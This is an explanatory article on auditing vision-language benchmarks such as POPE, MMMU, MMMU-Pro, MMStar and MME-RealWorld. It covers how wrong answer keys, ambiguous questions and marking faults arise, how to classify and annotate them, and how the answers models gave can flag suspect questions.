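# Flawed questions in vision-language benchmarks: how to classify, find and count them, and what they do to scores

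## How a picture-and-question test is built and marked

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Researchers compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of pictures and questions that every model answers under the same conditions. Each question has a stored answer, called the answer key, and a program marks the model's reply against it. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. Websites publish rankings of models, called leaderboards, based on accuracy or another score.

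Marking depends on the answer key being correct. When Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled the pictures in a widely used benchmark for *RePOPE*, they found a photograph of a scooter that the key lists as a motorcycle. A model therefore loses the point if it tells the two vehicles apart and gains it if it confuses them. A question like this is flawed, meaning that a fault in the picture, text, options or key prevents its marking from showing whether the model understood the picture and question. Auditing a benchmark means searching for flawed questions, then estimating how many there are and how they affect scores.

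### Six benchmarks

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a set of yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". It tests whether models report objects that are not in the picture, an error known as object hallucination. VQA-v2 (2017) is more general. Crowd workers wrote its questions about everyday photographs, and models answer in a few words of their own.

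*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests expert knowledge with college-level problems in 30 subjects, from music to engineering. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a harder version. It drops questions that language models could answer without the picture, raises the number of options from four to ten, and adds a copy of every question as a screenshot or photo.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) presents MMStar, a set of questions selected from six older benchmarks that can't be answered without their pictures. The questions in MME-RealWorld (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) are about large, detailed images, such as satellite photographs and surveillance footage. People wrote these questions to be hard for models.

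| Benchmark | Questions | Answer format | Score from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 3,000 in each of three sets | yes/no | 50% |
| VQA-v2 | over a million | free text | no fixed value |
| MMMU | 11,550 | 94% multiple choice, 6% open | 22.1% (validation part) |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730, each also as an image | multiple choice, up to ten options | 12.8% |
| MMStar | 1,500 | multiple choice | 24.6% |
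| MME-RealWorld | 29,429 | multiple choice, five options | 20% |

### Answer formats and chance scores

The key to a multiple-choice question is a letter. The marking program has to find the model's letter in a reply that may run to several paragraphs, so the prompt prescribes a format. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a commercial tester's results page, gives an example in which the model reasons step by step and must end with a line that contains "Answer:" and a letter. A search pattern then extracts the letter. Vals AI had to adapt its pattern because some models added formatting marks. If the pattern misses a correct letter, the model loses the point even though the question is sound, and correcting the key will not fix this marking fault.

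Marking faults can have a large effect on scores. On the Vals AI leaderboard, which uses the easier four-option questions, Qwen 3.5 Plus scores 22.77%, slightly below random guessing. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family, scores 81.91%. Lost or cut-off answers seem a more likely cause of the low score than poor vision, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

The chance score is what a model would get on average by picking at random, which is 100% divided by the number of options. MMMU's chance score is 22.1%, below the 25% expected with four options, partly because some of its questions are open, with no list to pick from. Always choosing the most common letter scores higher on MMMU, at 26.8%. The chance score also depends on the marking rule. MMBench, one of the sources of MMStar, gives credit only if the model picks the right option under every rotation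 of the option order, so its chance score is close to zero.

Chance scores are needed to read a change in accuracy. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, and let *c* be the chance score. Its accuracy is then

*K* + (1 − *K*) × *c*.

Yue and colleagues measured OpenAI's GPT-4o at 64.7% on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, where *c* is 24.9%. Solving for *K* gives 53%. With ten options, *c* falls to 12.8% and the formula predicts 59.0%, but GPT-4o scored 54.0%. The loss of lucky guesses therefore explains only 5.7 points of the 10.7-point drop. The formula is crude, since models usually rule out some options before they guess. Still, something else about the added options lowered GPT-4o's score. They may have been more tempting than the old ones, or a few of them may also have been correct.

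Yes/no questions are simpler to mark because the program only has to look for the word "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues chose the format partly for this reason, after finding that methods that search a model's free description for object names can misclassify the objects. They acknowledge that a model occasionally replies without either word. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each answer, such as POPE, a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%, the same as random guessing would on average.

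Free text is the hardest format to mark, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. A strict comparison marks "bicycle" wrong if the key is "bike". For each question, VQA-v2 stores the answers of ten people and gives full credit to a reply that at least three of them gave. A newer method uses a second language model to decide whether the reply and the key mean the same thing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of another testing company, lists this method for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions of which 272 include an image. The second model can also be wrong, so this method replaces one kind of marking fault with a rarer and less predictable one. Guessing scores almost nothing if the answer is a name or a long number, but a good deal more if the question is about the colour of a car or the number of dogs, so free text has no single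 chance score.

### Precision, recall and F1

POPE's main score is F1 rather than accuracy, and wrong answer keys affect the two differently. Suppose a model is asked "Is there a dog in the image?" about ten pictures, five with a dog and five without. It answers "yes" to four of the dog pictures and two of the others, and "no" to the rest. It has four true positives (correct "yes"), two false positives (wrong "yes"), one false negative (wrong "no") and three true negatives (correct "no").

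- Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct: 4 out of 6, or 66.7%.
- Recall is the share of the real dogs that the model reported: 4 out of 5, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 72.7%.

The model's accuracy is 7 out of 10, or 70%. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false positives and the false negatives. The formula does not include true negatives.

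Always answering "yes" can give a higher F1 than guessing at random. A model that answers "yes" to all ten pictures has 50% precision and 100% recall, so its F1 is 66.7%, while a coin flip gets about 50%. Li and colleagues tested a model named MultiModal-GPT that answered "yes" to every question in two of POPE's three sets. Its F1 was 66.67%, which is not evidence of good vision because the same answers would get that score without looking at the pictures.

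Two models can also have similar F1 scores even though one answers "yes" more often than the other. In Neuhaus and Hein's results, averaged over POPE's three sets with the original keys, InternVL2.5-26B has an F1 of 90.1% and Ovis2-8B has 90.0%. InternVL2.5-26B answers "yes" more often, with 93.5% recall and 87.1% precision, while Ovis2-8B has 86.0% recall and 94.5% precision. If the wrong keys are mostly on "yes" questions, or mostly on "no" questions, correcting them will affect the two models differently.

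### Where the questions come from

Most of MMMU's questions come from textbooks and online material, including college exams and quizzes. More than 50 university students collected them, and wrote new ones where necessary. Copying can lose information that a question depends on. A textbook exercise may rely on a table two pages earlier, and 854 of MMMU's questions use more than one picture, any of which can go missing. Yue and colleagues also advised the students to prefer questions whose answers were in a separate document or at the back of the book, to lower the risk that models had already been trained on the answers. Someone then had to match each question with its answer, and a slip of one line produces a wrong key. The cleaning steps in the paper target duplicates, formatting, typing errors and very easy questions, so a wrong key can pass all of them.

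POPE saved work by reusing existing labels. Its 500 pictures come from MSCOCO, a 2014 image collection in which people set out to mark every instance of 80 kinds of object. If a picture's labels include a dog, the key to the dog question is "yes". If they do not, the key is "no", which is correct only if the labellers did not miss a dog. Neuhaus and Hein found that the labellers had missed people in the background and behind glass, and chairs half hidden by a tennis player. Such misses are more likely to produce wrong keys in POPE's hardest set, which contains questions about the unlabelled objects that most often appear with the labelled ones. For example, if a picture has a labelled dining table but no labelled chair, the set is likely to include a chair question with the key "no", even though the picture may well contain a chair.

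Labels from software are even cheaper. Li and colleagues rebuilt POPE with objects that an automatic image-segmentation tool found. On the hardest set, the F1 of one model, MiniGPT-4, fell from 71.37% to 62.70%. They attributed the drop to the tool's finer-grained labels, which made the questions harder. Labelling errors could just as well explain some of the drop, and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

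Crowd workers create a different problem because they don't all define categories the same way. MSCOCO's labellers disagreed about whether a teddy bear is a bear and whether an airport vehicle is a car, so the answer key for a question about such objects depends on who labelled the picture. Recruiting more selectively does more to ensure that workers know the subject than that they share definitions. *CMMMU* (2024), a Chinese counterpart of MMMU, used only crowd workers who were at least undergraduates, so that they could verify the questions and explanations they collected.

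Experts and trained annotators make fewer careless errors, but benchmark builders tend to give them harder work. Zhang and colleagues employed 25 professional annotators and 7 specialists for MME-RealWorld, and required that the object asked about fill no more than a tenth of the picture. One question involves counting 133 vehicles. The wrong options are text from elsewhere in the image or close variants of the right answer, and a fifth option lets the model answer that none of the others is correct. Each of these choices makes the test harder for models and for the person who writes the answer key. An annotator can miscount the vehicles, or miss a tiny sign and wrongly mark the fifth option as correct. At least two researchers cross-checked each annotation, which should catch many of these errors, though two people can overlook the same small object.

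Models now write questions too. Zhang and colleagues object that model-written annotations can be no better than the model behind them, and the best model in their tests reached only about 50% accuracy. They are right in principle, but that figure overstates the problem because it comes from 2024 models on a test designed to defeat them. For MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o drafted the additional options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the result in two rounds. Even so, going from four options to ten raises the number of supposedly wrong answers per question from three to nine, and any one of them may turn out to be defensible. Machine-translating a benchmark can also pair a Chinese question with a picture full of English text, so Zhang and colleagues collected new pictures for much of their Chinese version.

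Benchmarks also reuse one another's questions, and all 1,500 in MMStar come from earlier sets. According to *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024), 790 are from SEED-Bench and MMBench and the rest are from four collections on science, diagrams and mathematics, including 100 from MMMU. A wrong key in MMMU can therefore reappear in MMMU-Pro and MMStar. MMStar's selection may even favour wrong keys, because its builders kept a question only if at most two of eight language models matched the key without the picture. A model that knows the right answer will not match a wrong key, which helps the question pass the filter. Three experts then reviewed the candidates for dependence on the picture, range of skills and difficulty. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* does not list correctness of the key among their criteria.

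### How little room is left at the top

When the best models scored 50 or 60%, a few bad answer keys hardly affected anyone's conclusions. But in late November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon shared the top score of 89% on Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, with Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. Artificial Analysis ran these tests itself, using the ten-option questions. Yue and colleagues estimated that the best human experts would score 85.4%, based on tests on the original MMMU rather than new ones.

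On the four-option version, Vals AI ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.64% on September 1, 2026, and Claude Opus 5 second with 89.88%. The gap between them is smaller than the standard deviation of Vals AI's scores, which it puts at about one percentage point. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

A model that scores 89% on 1,730 questions is marked wrong on about 190 of them. If, for example, the answer key were wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that answered those 87 or so correctly would be marked wrong on all of them. Nearly half of its 190 apparent errors would then be caused by mistakes in the answer key.

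## Deciding what is wrong with a question

If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. If two options are right and the key lists only one, a model that understands the picture may pick either, so it gets the point only by luck. If no option is right, understanding the picture doesn't help. Because these flaws affect scores differently, an auditor has to record what is wrong with a question. A useful record includes both the state of the answer key and the cause of the fault.

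### The state of the answer key

In *Information Density Principle for MLLM Benchmarks*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) audited 19 benchmarks. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, another name for a vision-language model.) A panel of five PhD candidates checked the questions that had given models trouble. The classification depends on whether the stored answer is correct and whether any other option is.

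| | No other option is correct | Another option is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored answer is correct** | sound question | several right answers |
| **Stored answer is incorrect** | no right answer | wrong key |

Every multiple-choice question belongs in exactly one of these four cells, so the counts of the three flawed states can be added without counting any question twice. The original names, from Li and colleagues (2025), are harder to follow. They call a wrong key an "annotation" fault in one place and an "option" fault in another, and they call a question with no right answer a "question" fault. Their "ambiguity" means that a question has several right answers, but the word also names a kind of difficulty in which models' answers shift between two options.

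The split only works if annotators share a standard for "correct". A workable one is that a careful person with the necessary knowledge could defend the answer from the picture and the text alone. An answer in the key can be true and still fail this standard, as when a question asks for a car's number plate that the photographer may remember but nobody else can read because the picture is blurred.

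Several of the clearest published examples come from MMLU, a text-only benchmark with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Like MMMU, it draws on textbooks, exams and online quizzes, so similar copying errors are likely in both. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 of its questions and released the result as MMLU-Redux. They found all three flawed states:

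- **Wrong key.** The stored answer to a virology question is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.
- **Several right answers.** A logic question treats (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect. The two formulas are equivalent.
- **No right answer.** Someone may have cut five options down to four and dropped the right one.

If one answer to a yes/no question is wrong, the other should be right, so a flawed question should have a wrong key unless its wording is loose enough to make both answers defensible. The only flaw Li and colleagues (2025) recorded in their sample of POPE was a wrong key, but the same panel found questions with two defensible answers in MME and HallusionBench, which also have two options per question.

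Free-text questions have no list of options to check, so one has "several right answers" if the marking rejects at least one defensible reply. Whether a question has this flaw therefore depends partly on the marking rule. In VQA-v2, if five of the ten annotators call an object a couch and the other five call it a sofa, both replies earn full credit and the question is sound.

### The cause of the fault

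A question's flaw can come from the picture, the wording, missing context, a mismatch between picture and question, or the answer options. A wrong answer key may have none of these causes. One labeller mistook a scooter for a motorcycle even though the picture was clear and the question was simple, and the annotator should record only a labelling error.

**Picture.** *DatBench* (DatologyAI Team, 2026), a cleaned collection of 33 datasets, excludes questions if the image resolution is too low to answer them. In some street scenes from MME-RealWorld, even a person could not recognise the object the question asks about. Blur is common in VizWiz, a dataset of phone photographs that blind people took to ask questions such as "has the milk expired?". *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) asked crowd workers why people had given different answers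 to nearly 45,000 questions. For 23.8% of the VizWiz questions, at least two of five workers blamed a poor picture, compared with only 2.6% of the questions from VQA-v2.

A sharp picture can also be ambiguous. *Visual Question* (2016), an earlier study of why people disagree, lists ambiguous visual content separately from ambiguous questions. For example, a dark shape on a sofa might be a cat or a cushion, and rewording the question will not settle which.

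**Wording.** A question can be unclear about what it refers to. VizWiz users often asked what "this" was in a photo of several things, and one set of answers included "store", "shopping area" and "shopping cart". A question can also be unclear in scope. In VQA-v2, people answered "Where are the baby elephants?" with "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad", which can all be true at once. Counting questions may not specify what to count. If a question about vehicles doesn't say whether to include bicycles, two careful annotators can arrive at different totals.

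**Missing context.** An econometrics question in MMLU begins "Consider again the VAR model of equation 16", but there is no equation 16. MMLU's law questions assume US law without mentioning it. Some of its machine-learning questions come from old quizzes but give no date, and their descriptions no longer apply.

**Mismatch.** *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately pairs a question about the base of the skull with a geometric diagram to test whether models object. A mix-up of file names could produce the same pair by accident. In milder mismatches, the picture shows the right object but not the relevant part, such as the front of a milk carton when the question asks for the date on the back.

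**Options.** Software that imports a question can split one option into two or lose another. In MMLU's college chemistry questions, Gema and colleagues often found part of the question listed as option A and the original option D missing.

### One cause can lead to different states

The chemistry error shows why an annotator should record the state and the cause separately. The original options A, B and C are now B, C and D. Suppose the importing software left the key's letter unchanged. If the right answer used to be A, B or C, it is still on the list under a new letter, so the question has a wrong key, and correcting the letter fixes it. If the right answer used to be D, it is no longer on the list, so the question has no right answer until someone restores the missing option.

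Missing context can also leave a question with no right answer or with several. If a question depends on an equation that isn't there, nobody can defend any answer to it. If a question assumes US law without saying so, the keyed answer is right in the United States, but another option may be right elsewhere.

What is wrong with a question also depends on its answer options. If a street sign in MME-RealWorld is too blurred to read, the fifth option ("none of the others") is arguably the right answer, so an answer key that names a particular shop is wrong. Without that option, the question would have no right answer.

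Different causes can also produce the same state. Ambiguous wording and duplicated options both create several right answers. Clearer wording would fix the ambiguity but not two options that mean the same thing.

Causes often occur together. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that more than 55% of their questions had three reasons for disagreement, counting only reasons that at least two workers gave. They also measured how much the presence of one reason raised the likelihood of a second, on a scale from 0 (no increase) to 100% (the second is always present too). When the first reason was "invalid question" and the second was "answer not in the picture", the figure was 89% in VizWiz and 87% in VQA-v2. They explain this by people's tendency to consider a question invalid if the picture does not contain the answer. An annotator who could tick only one cause would have to choose between two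 descriptions of the same fault, so the record should allow one state and any number of causes.

### A procedure for annotators

Gema and colleagues had their annotators check, in order, whether the question is clear, the options are clear, any option is correct, more than one is correct, and the key matches. Each question gets a single label. This is quick, but a badly worded question that also has a wrong key is counted only as badly worded, so the wrong key is missing from the statistics. The following version separates the question's state from the causes.

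1. Hide the key. Open the picture at full size and list every answer that the picture and text support. In a multiple-choice question, consider each option separately.
2. Reveal the key and compare it with the list.
   - The key is the only answer on the list: sound question.
   - The key is on the list with at least one other answer: several right answers.
   - The key is not on the list, but another answer is: wrong key.
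   - The list is empty: no right answer.
3. Before recording a flaw, look up the source of the question or ask someone who knows the subject. If the key turns out to be defensible, add it to the list and repeat step 2.
4. Tick every cause that applies: picture, wording, missing context, mismatch, options, or a labelling slip.
5. Read some of the replies that the marking program rejected. If a reply gives the key's answer in other words, record a marking fault, even if the question is sound.
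6. If the state is still in doubt, record it as unsettled and pass the question to a specialist.

Hiding the key at the start matters because it is easy to find reasons for an answer you have already seen. Step 3 guards against annotators recording their own ignorance as a flaw in the question. Looking up the source does not always settle the answer. For a question about Ethiopians' views in 2013 of how corrupt their political parties were, Gema and colleagues found one source that seems to confirm the key and another that conflicts with it, so the question belongs under "unsettled".

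Li and colleagues (2025) had rules for merging the verdicts of five panel members who checked the same question. If at least three accept the key, the question counts as sound. It also counts as sound if two accept the key and two others find no right answer, on the assumption that the two who accept it know the subject. In a tie between flawed states, a wrong key takes precedence over several right answers, and several right answers over none. The two-person rule protects specialist questions, but it can also count a question with no right answer as sound if two people accept a plausible key they can't test.

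Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between annotators. It is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. In five MMLU subjects with many errors, the kappa for the type of fault ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 0.96 in formal logic. The range was almost the same, 0.64 to 1.0, for the simpler judgement of whether a question had any fault. This suggests that annotators who agreed that a question was flawed seldom disagreed about the type of fault. The gap between subjects makes sense, because answers in formal logic can be proved.

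Agreement was lower among Bhattacharya and colleagues' crowd workers, who could tick any of ten labels, with kappas around 0.5. In *MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025), a test of systems that search for pictures and text before they answer, two annotators reached 0.74 on whether a question was ambiguous. These tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but it seems harder to agree on whether a question is ambiguous, or on which of several reasons apply, than on whether a formula matches the answer key. An audit should therefore report agreement for each type of fault.

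### Published schemes compared

Most published schemes mix states with causes. *DatBench* discards a question if it is ambiguous, its label is incorrect, or the resolution is too low. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark filtered from 18 older ones, uses four labels: ground-truth error (an error in the answer key), ambiguous question, scorer risk (a marking fault) and no issue. MMLU-Redux has five error categories, two for unclear questions and options and three for the answer key.

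Bhattacharya and colleagues list nine reasons why people's answers differ, plus an "other" category. Six concern the picture and question: low-quality image, answer not present, invalid, difficult, ambiguous and subjective. Three concern the answers: synonyms, different levels of detail ("granular") and careless replies ("spam").

| Fault | Li and colleagues (2025) | *DatBench* | Yuan and colleagues | Gema and colleagues | Bhattacharya and colleagues |
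|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | annotation | incorrectly labelled | ground-truth error | wrong ground truth | – |
| Several right answers | ambiguity | ambiguous | ambiguous question | multiple correct answers | ambiguous, subjective |
| No right answer | question | – | ground-truth error or ambiguous question | no correct answer | answer not present, invalid |
| Unreadable picture | – | resolution too low | ambiguous question | – | low-quality image |
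| Unclear wording | – | ambiguous | ambiguous question | bad question clarity | ambiguous, invalid |
| Missing context | – | – | ambiguous question | bad question clarity | answer not present |
| Faulty options | – | – | – | bad options clarity | – |
| Marking fault | – | – | scorer risk | – | synonyms, granular |

A dash means the scheme has no separate label for the fault. Annotators may still have put questions with that fault under a related label.

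All four schemes for classifying benchmark errors have a label for wrong answer keys. The VizWiz reasons have no such label because they explain why people's answers differ, and those answers are the key.

The word "ambiguous" causes the most trouble because papers define it differently. Li and colleagues (2025) use it when the keyed answer is right but another option is too. Bhattacharya and colleagues use it when the picture is good and the question is valid, but together they have more than one interpretation. Yuan and colleagues include underspecified questions, questions with more than one answer and questions with too little evidence, so their label covers both questions with several right answers and questions with none. If one audit finds 5% of a benchmark ambiguous and another finds 15%, the difference may come entirely from the definitions.

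Each scheme also has gaps. Li and colleagues (2025) record states but no causes, so their figures cannot separate bad pictures from bad wording. In *DatBench*, a question can be removed for more than one reason, so the percentages for the three reasons may add up to more than the share of questions removed. MMLU-Redux comes closest to covering both states and causes, but it has no labels for picture flaws and gives each question only one label.

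None of the five includes contradictions. *MMPCBench* has separate types for conflicts between picture and text, between two pictures, and within the text. The conflict between two pictures is worth adding to an audit of MMMU, because many MMMU questions use more than one picture.

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) regroups the VizWiz reasons by where the problem is. Low picture quality counts as a picture problem, and invalid or subjective questions count as text problems. Ambiguity and answers that are not in the picture count as problems of the two together. This grouping helps with repairs because it identifies the part that needs replacing. But it puts all ambiguity in the combined group, whereas the older list in *Visual Question* separates ambiguous questions from ambiguous pictures. The older distinction is more practical for an auditor, because an ambiguous question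 needs rewording and an ambiguous picture needs a new photograph.

### Hard questions and flawed questions

A question can be sound even if every model and most people get it wrong. The "difficult" reason in the VizWiz scheme covers questions that need expertise, such as whether an insect bite caused a rash, and questions that need a lot of effort, such as counting the sheep in a crowded field. Workers gave this reason for about 12% of the VQA-v2 questions and 3% of the VizWiz ones.

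A question is sound if the best-qualified person, with unlimited time, would arrive at a single answer from what it provides. The sheep question passes if the picture shows every animal clearly enough to count. The rash question is less certain, because a dermatologist might recognise the bite at once or might need to examine the patient. If an examination is needed, the photograph is not enough to answer the question, and the question is flawed.

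If a person can read a sign by zooming in on the original file, the picture is large enough for a question about that sign. Some software shrinks pictures before the model processes them, which may make the sign illegible. That is a limitation of the system under test, and the question is still sound.

Applying the test takes someone who knows the subject, and audits without such a person can go wrong. *DatBench* relies on a judge model, a strong AI model that decides whether a question or its answer key is faulty, and the DatologyAI team acknowledge that it may mistake valid specialist reasoning for a defect. People judging questions outside their own field can make the same mistake.

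Models' failure to answer a question is weak evidence that the question is flawed. Yuan and colleagues call questions "pseudo-hard" if they seem difficult only because of a flaw. They checked the 695 questions that none of their 12 models had answered correctly and confirmed a flaw in 27.8%. Most of the rest were presumably just hard, though some may have had flaws that the reviewers missed. Li and colleagues (2025) recommend writing questions that people can answer with common sense and models cannot. Flaws in such questions would be easier to spot, but a benchmark like MMMU can't follow this advice because it exists to test expert knowledge.

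### Flawed questions and marking faults

Marking faults can occur even when the question is sound. Yuan and colleagues name four sources: synonyms, equivalent mathematical expressions, rounding and mismatched formats. An auditor can test for a marking fault by showing a careful person the question, the key and the model's reply. If that person judges that the reply gives the same answer as the key, the fault is in the marking program. If the reply gives a different but equally defensible answer, the question has more than one right answer.

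The same pair of words can lead to a marking error in one format and a flawed question in another. Suppose a question asks for the shape of a table, the key is "circular" and the model replies "round". In a free-text benchmark, a program that rejects "round" has made a marking error. If the question is multiple choice and lists "round" as option B and "circular" as option C, the program is right to treat B and C as different replies, and the fault is in the options.

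Answers that differ only in their level of detail are harder to classify. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of two people who answer "plane" and "Boeing". If the key is "plane", "Boeing" is correct and more specific, so rejecting it is a marking fault. If the key is "Boeing", "plane" is true but less specific, and whether it deserves the point depends on how much detail the question asked for. If the question was only "What is this?", the wording is at fault and the question has several right answers.

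Rounding is similar. If the key is 3.14 and the question asks for two decimal places, 3.1 is wrong. If the question does not mention decimals, a program that rejects 3.1 is too strict and the wording is too vague, so the annotator should record both problems.

This distinction affects what an audit's total means. Yuan and colleagues removed questions with scorer risk along with questions that have wrong keys or ambiguous wording, so the share they removed is not a flaw rate. Some of the removed questions would be fine with a better marking program.

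### Loose words and honest disagreement

If a picture shows a teddy bear and the question is "Is there a bear in the image?", a person can defend both "yes" and "no". Whichever is the key, the question has several right answers, because "bear" can be read to include or exclude teddy bears. Neuhaus and Hein met this problem when they relabelled POPE's pictures, and it affects every question that relies on an everyday category.

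One objection is that the benchmark may have a written definition of "bear", but that settles the matter only if the prompt includes the definition. Otherwise the model has to guess which meaning the labellers had in mind. Another objection is that ordinary usage may be clear enough. If nine out of ten people say that a toy is not a bear, an auditor could reasonably decide that "no" is the only right answer. Any threshold for agreement is a judgement call, but an auditor can make it transparent by asking several people and publishing the threshold with the results.

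The threshold can't be full agreement, though. All ten people who answered a VizWiz question gave the same answer for only 3% of the questions, so by that standard nearly the whole dataset would be flawed. A looser standard would flag far fewer questions. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) reports that at least two people gave the same answer to 97.7% of the questions, and more than three did for 72.8%.

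Little of the disagreement comes from carelessness. In the combined data from VizWiz and VQA-v2, workers gave ambiguity as a reason for 81.3% of the questions with differing answers, levels of detail for 72.9%, synonyms for 68.3% and careless answers for only about 1.1%. Whether an auditor should count such a question as flawed depends on how the benchmark marks the differing answers. Synonyms do no harm if the scoring program accepts all of them, and subjective questions do no harm if every reasonable opinion is marked correct. But a question about whether a dress is beautiful is flawed if the benchmark stores only one answer, however carefully someone chose it.

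When people give different answers to a question, the parts of the picture they are referring to can help identify the cause. *VQA Therapy* (2023) sorts questions by whether all the answers refer to the same part of the picture or to different parts. "Round" and "circular" describe the same table, so they differ only in wording. In an example from Bhattacharya and colleagues, seven people answered "pillows", two "blanket" and one "sheets". These are different objects, which suggests that the question did not make clear which one it was about. The check does not work for careless answers or invalid questions, and *VQA Therapy* excludes both because they do not correspond to any part of the picture.

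### Questions that are unanswerable on purpose

Some benchmarks include unanswerable questions to test whether a model will object. VizWiz has many by accident, since its users could not check their own photographs. Annotators could reply "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image", and *VizWiz Grand Challenge* counts a question as unanswerable if at least half of its replies were one of these. A model can match these stored answers by giving the same reply, so a photo too blurred to answer from does not make the question flawed.

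*MMPCBench* takes questions from existing benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, and deliberately damages them in 12 ways to produce 3,146 flawed ones. It hides parts of pictures, makes the wording vague, inserts contradictions or swaps pictures between questions. A model gets credit for detecting the error only if it explicitly points out that something is wrong with the input.

The skull question with the geometric diagram is therefore sound in *MMPCBench*. The same pair would have no right answer in MMMU-Pro, where the scoring program looks for an option letter. An annotator or judge model given only the picture and text cannot tell these cases apart, so both need to know how the benchmark scores replies. Multiple-choice benchmarks can also test whether a model objects to a question. Wang and colleagues mention MuirBench, which pairs each ordinary question with an unanswerable version.

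A question deliberately damaged to make it unanswerable may still be answerable, which is a flaw of its own. In the mildest version of the hidden-picture questions in *MMPCBench*, about 30% of the visual information is missing. If what remains is enough to solve the problem, a model that solves it loses the point for not reporting the missing information, so the answer key is in effect wrong. To guard against this, *MMPCBench* had two graduate students check whether each question really was unanswerable, with a third to settle disagreements. The kappa for these checks was 0.85.

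## Finding suspect questions from the answers models gave

Few teams have time to check every question by hand. At five minutes per question, checking all 29,429 questions in MME-RealWorld would take about 2,450 hours. But a test run normally saves each model's answer to each question, and an auditor can use these answers to decide where to look first. Some answer patterns are rare when a question is sound. A question that shows one of these patterns is a suspect, meaning that a signal has flagged it but nobody has checked it.

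Suppose twelve models answer four multiple-choice questions, and the key to each is A. The table shows how many models chose each option.

| Pattern | A (key) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model fails | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Most models agree on an answer the key rejects | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| The votes split between two answers | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak models do better than strong ones | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

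The counts in the last row look ordinary. They are suspicious only if the four models that chose A have the lowest scores on the rest of the benchmark.

### Every model fails

When every model's answer differs from the key, the question is more suspect if more models were tested. If three models guess independently among four options, all of them miss the key 42% of the time, compared with about 3% for twelve models. So if a large group of models all miss the key, they are probably not just guessing blindly. Either the question is hard in a way that pulls models towards wrong answers, or the key is wrong.

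Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 3,076 text questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve missed the same 107 questions. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed the answer keys and judged 65 of the 107 (61%) wrong, outdated or ambiguous. It also reviewed 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, and found fault with only 60 (13%).

The yield may be lower for picture questions. In Yuan and colleagues' study, people confirmed a flaw in 27.8% of the questions that all the models failed. No clinician reviewed the 107 medical keys, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Vision-language models also fail many sound questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from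 them. Models from several companies got this one wrong. Across the whole test, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception.

A question that every model fails lowers all scores equally, so it can't change the ranking. The 107 medical questions only reduce the highest possible score by about 3.5 percentage points. An auditor who cares mainly about rankings should therefore spend more time on questions that some models get right.

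### Most models agree on an answer the key rejects

The all-fail signal doesn't take into account which answers the models gave instead of the keyed one. On 94 of the 107 medical questions, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer. A wrong answer key is an obvious possible explanation for this much agreement, since independent guesses would spread over the wrong options.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, tested this idea on MMLU in a preprint of December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance concluded that the key was wrong in 63 cases and could not settle the other six. The experts behind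 MMLU-Redux had already found 34 of the 63 wrong keys, and the other 29 were new.

One of the questions is about an American who buys an entertainment system made in China. The keyed answer is that US net exports and GDP both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

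The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third option for the other. Automatically replacing the key with the models' answer would therefore have introduced two new errors.

In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) ran a larger audit of picture questions. They asked 30 open vision-language models yes/no questions of the form "Is there a [object] in the image?". On 837 questions, at least 27 models gave answers that contradicted the label. Mohammad and Younis mixed these suspect questions with 250 randomly chosen control questions of the same types and gave them all to Claude Opus 5.5. It saw the picture and the question, but not the label or the models' answers, and marked each object as visible, absent or unsure.

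| | Suspects | Random controls |
|---|---|---|
| Label judged wrong | 722 | 6 |
| Unclear | 107 | 32 |
| Label judged right | 8 | 212 |
| Total | 837 | 250 |

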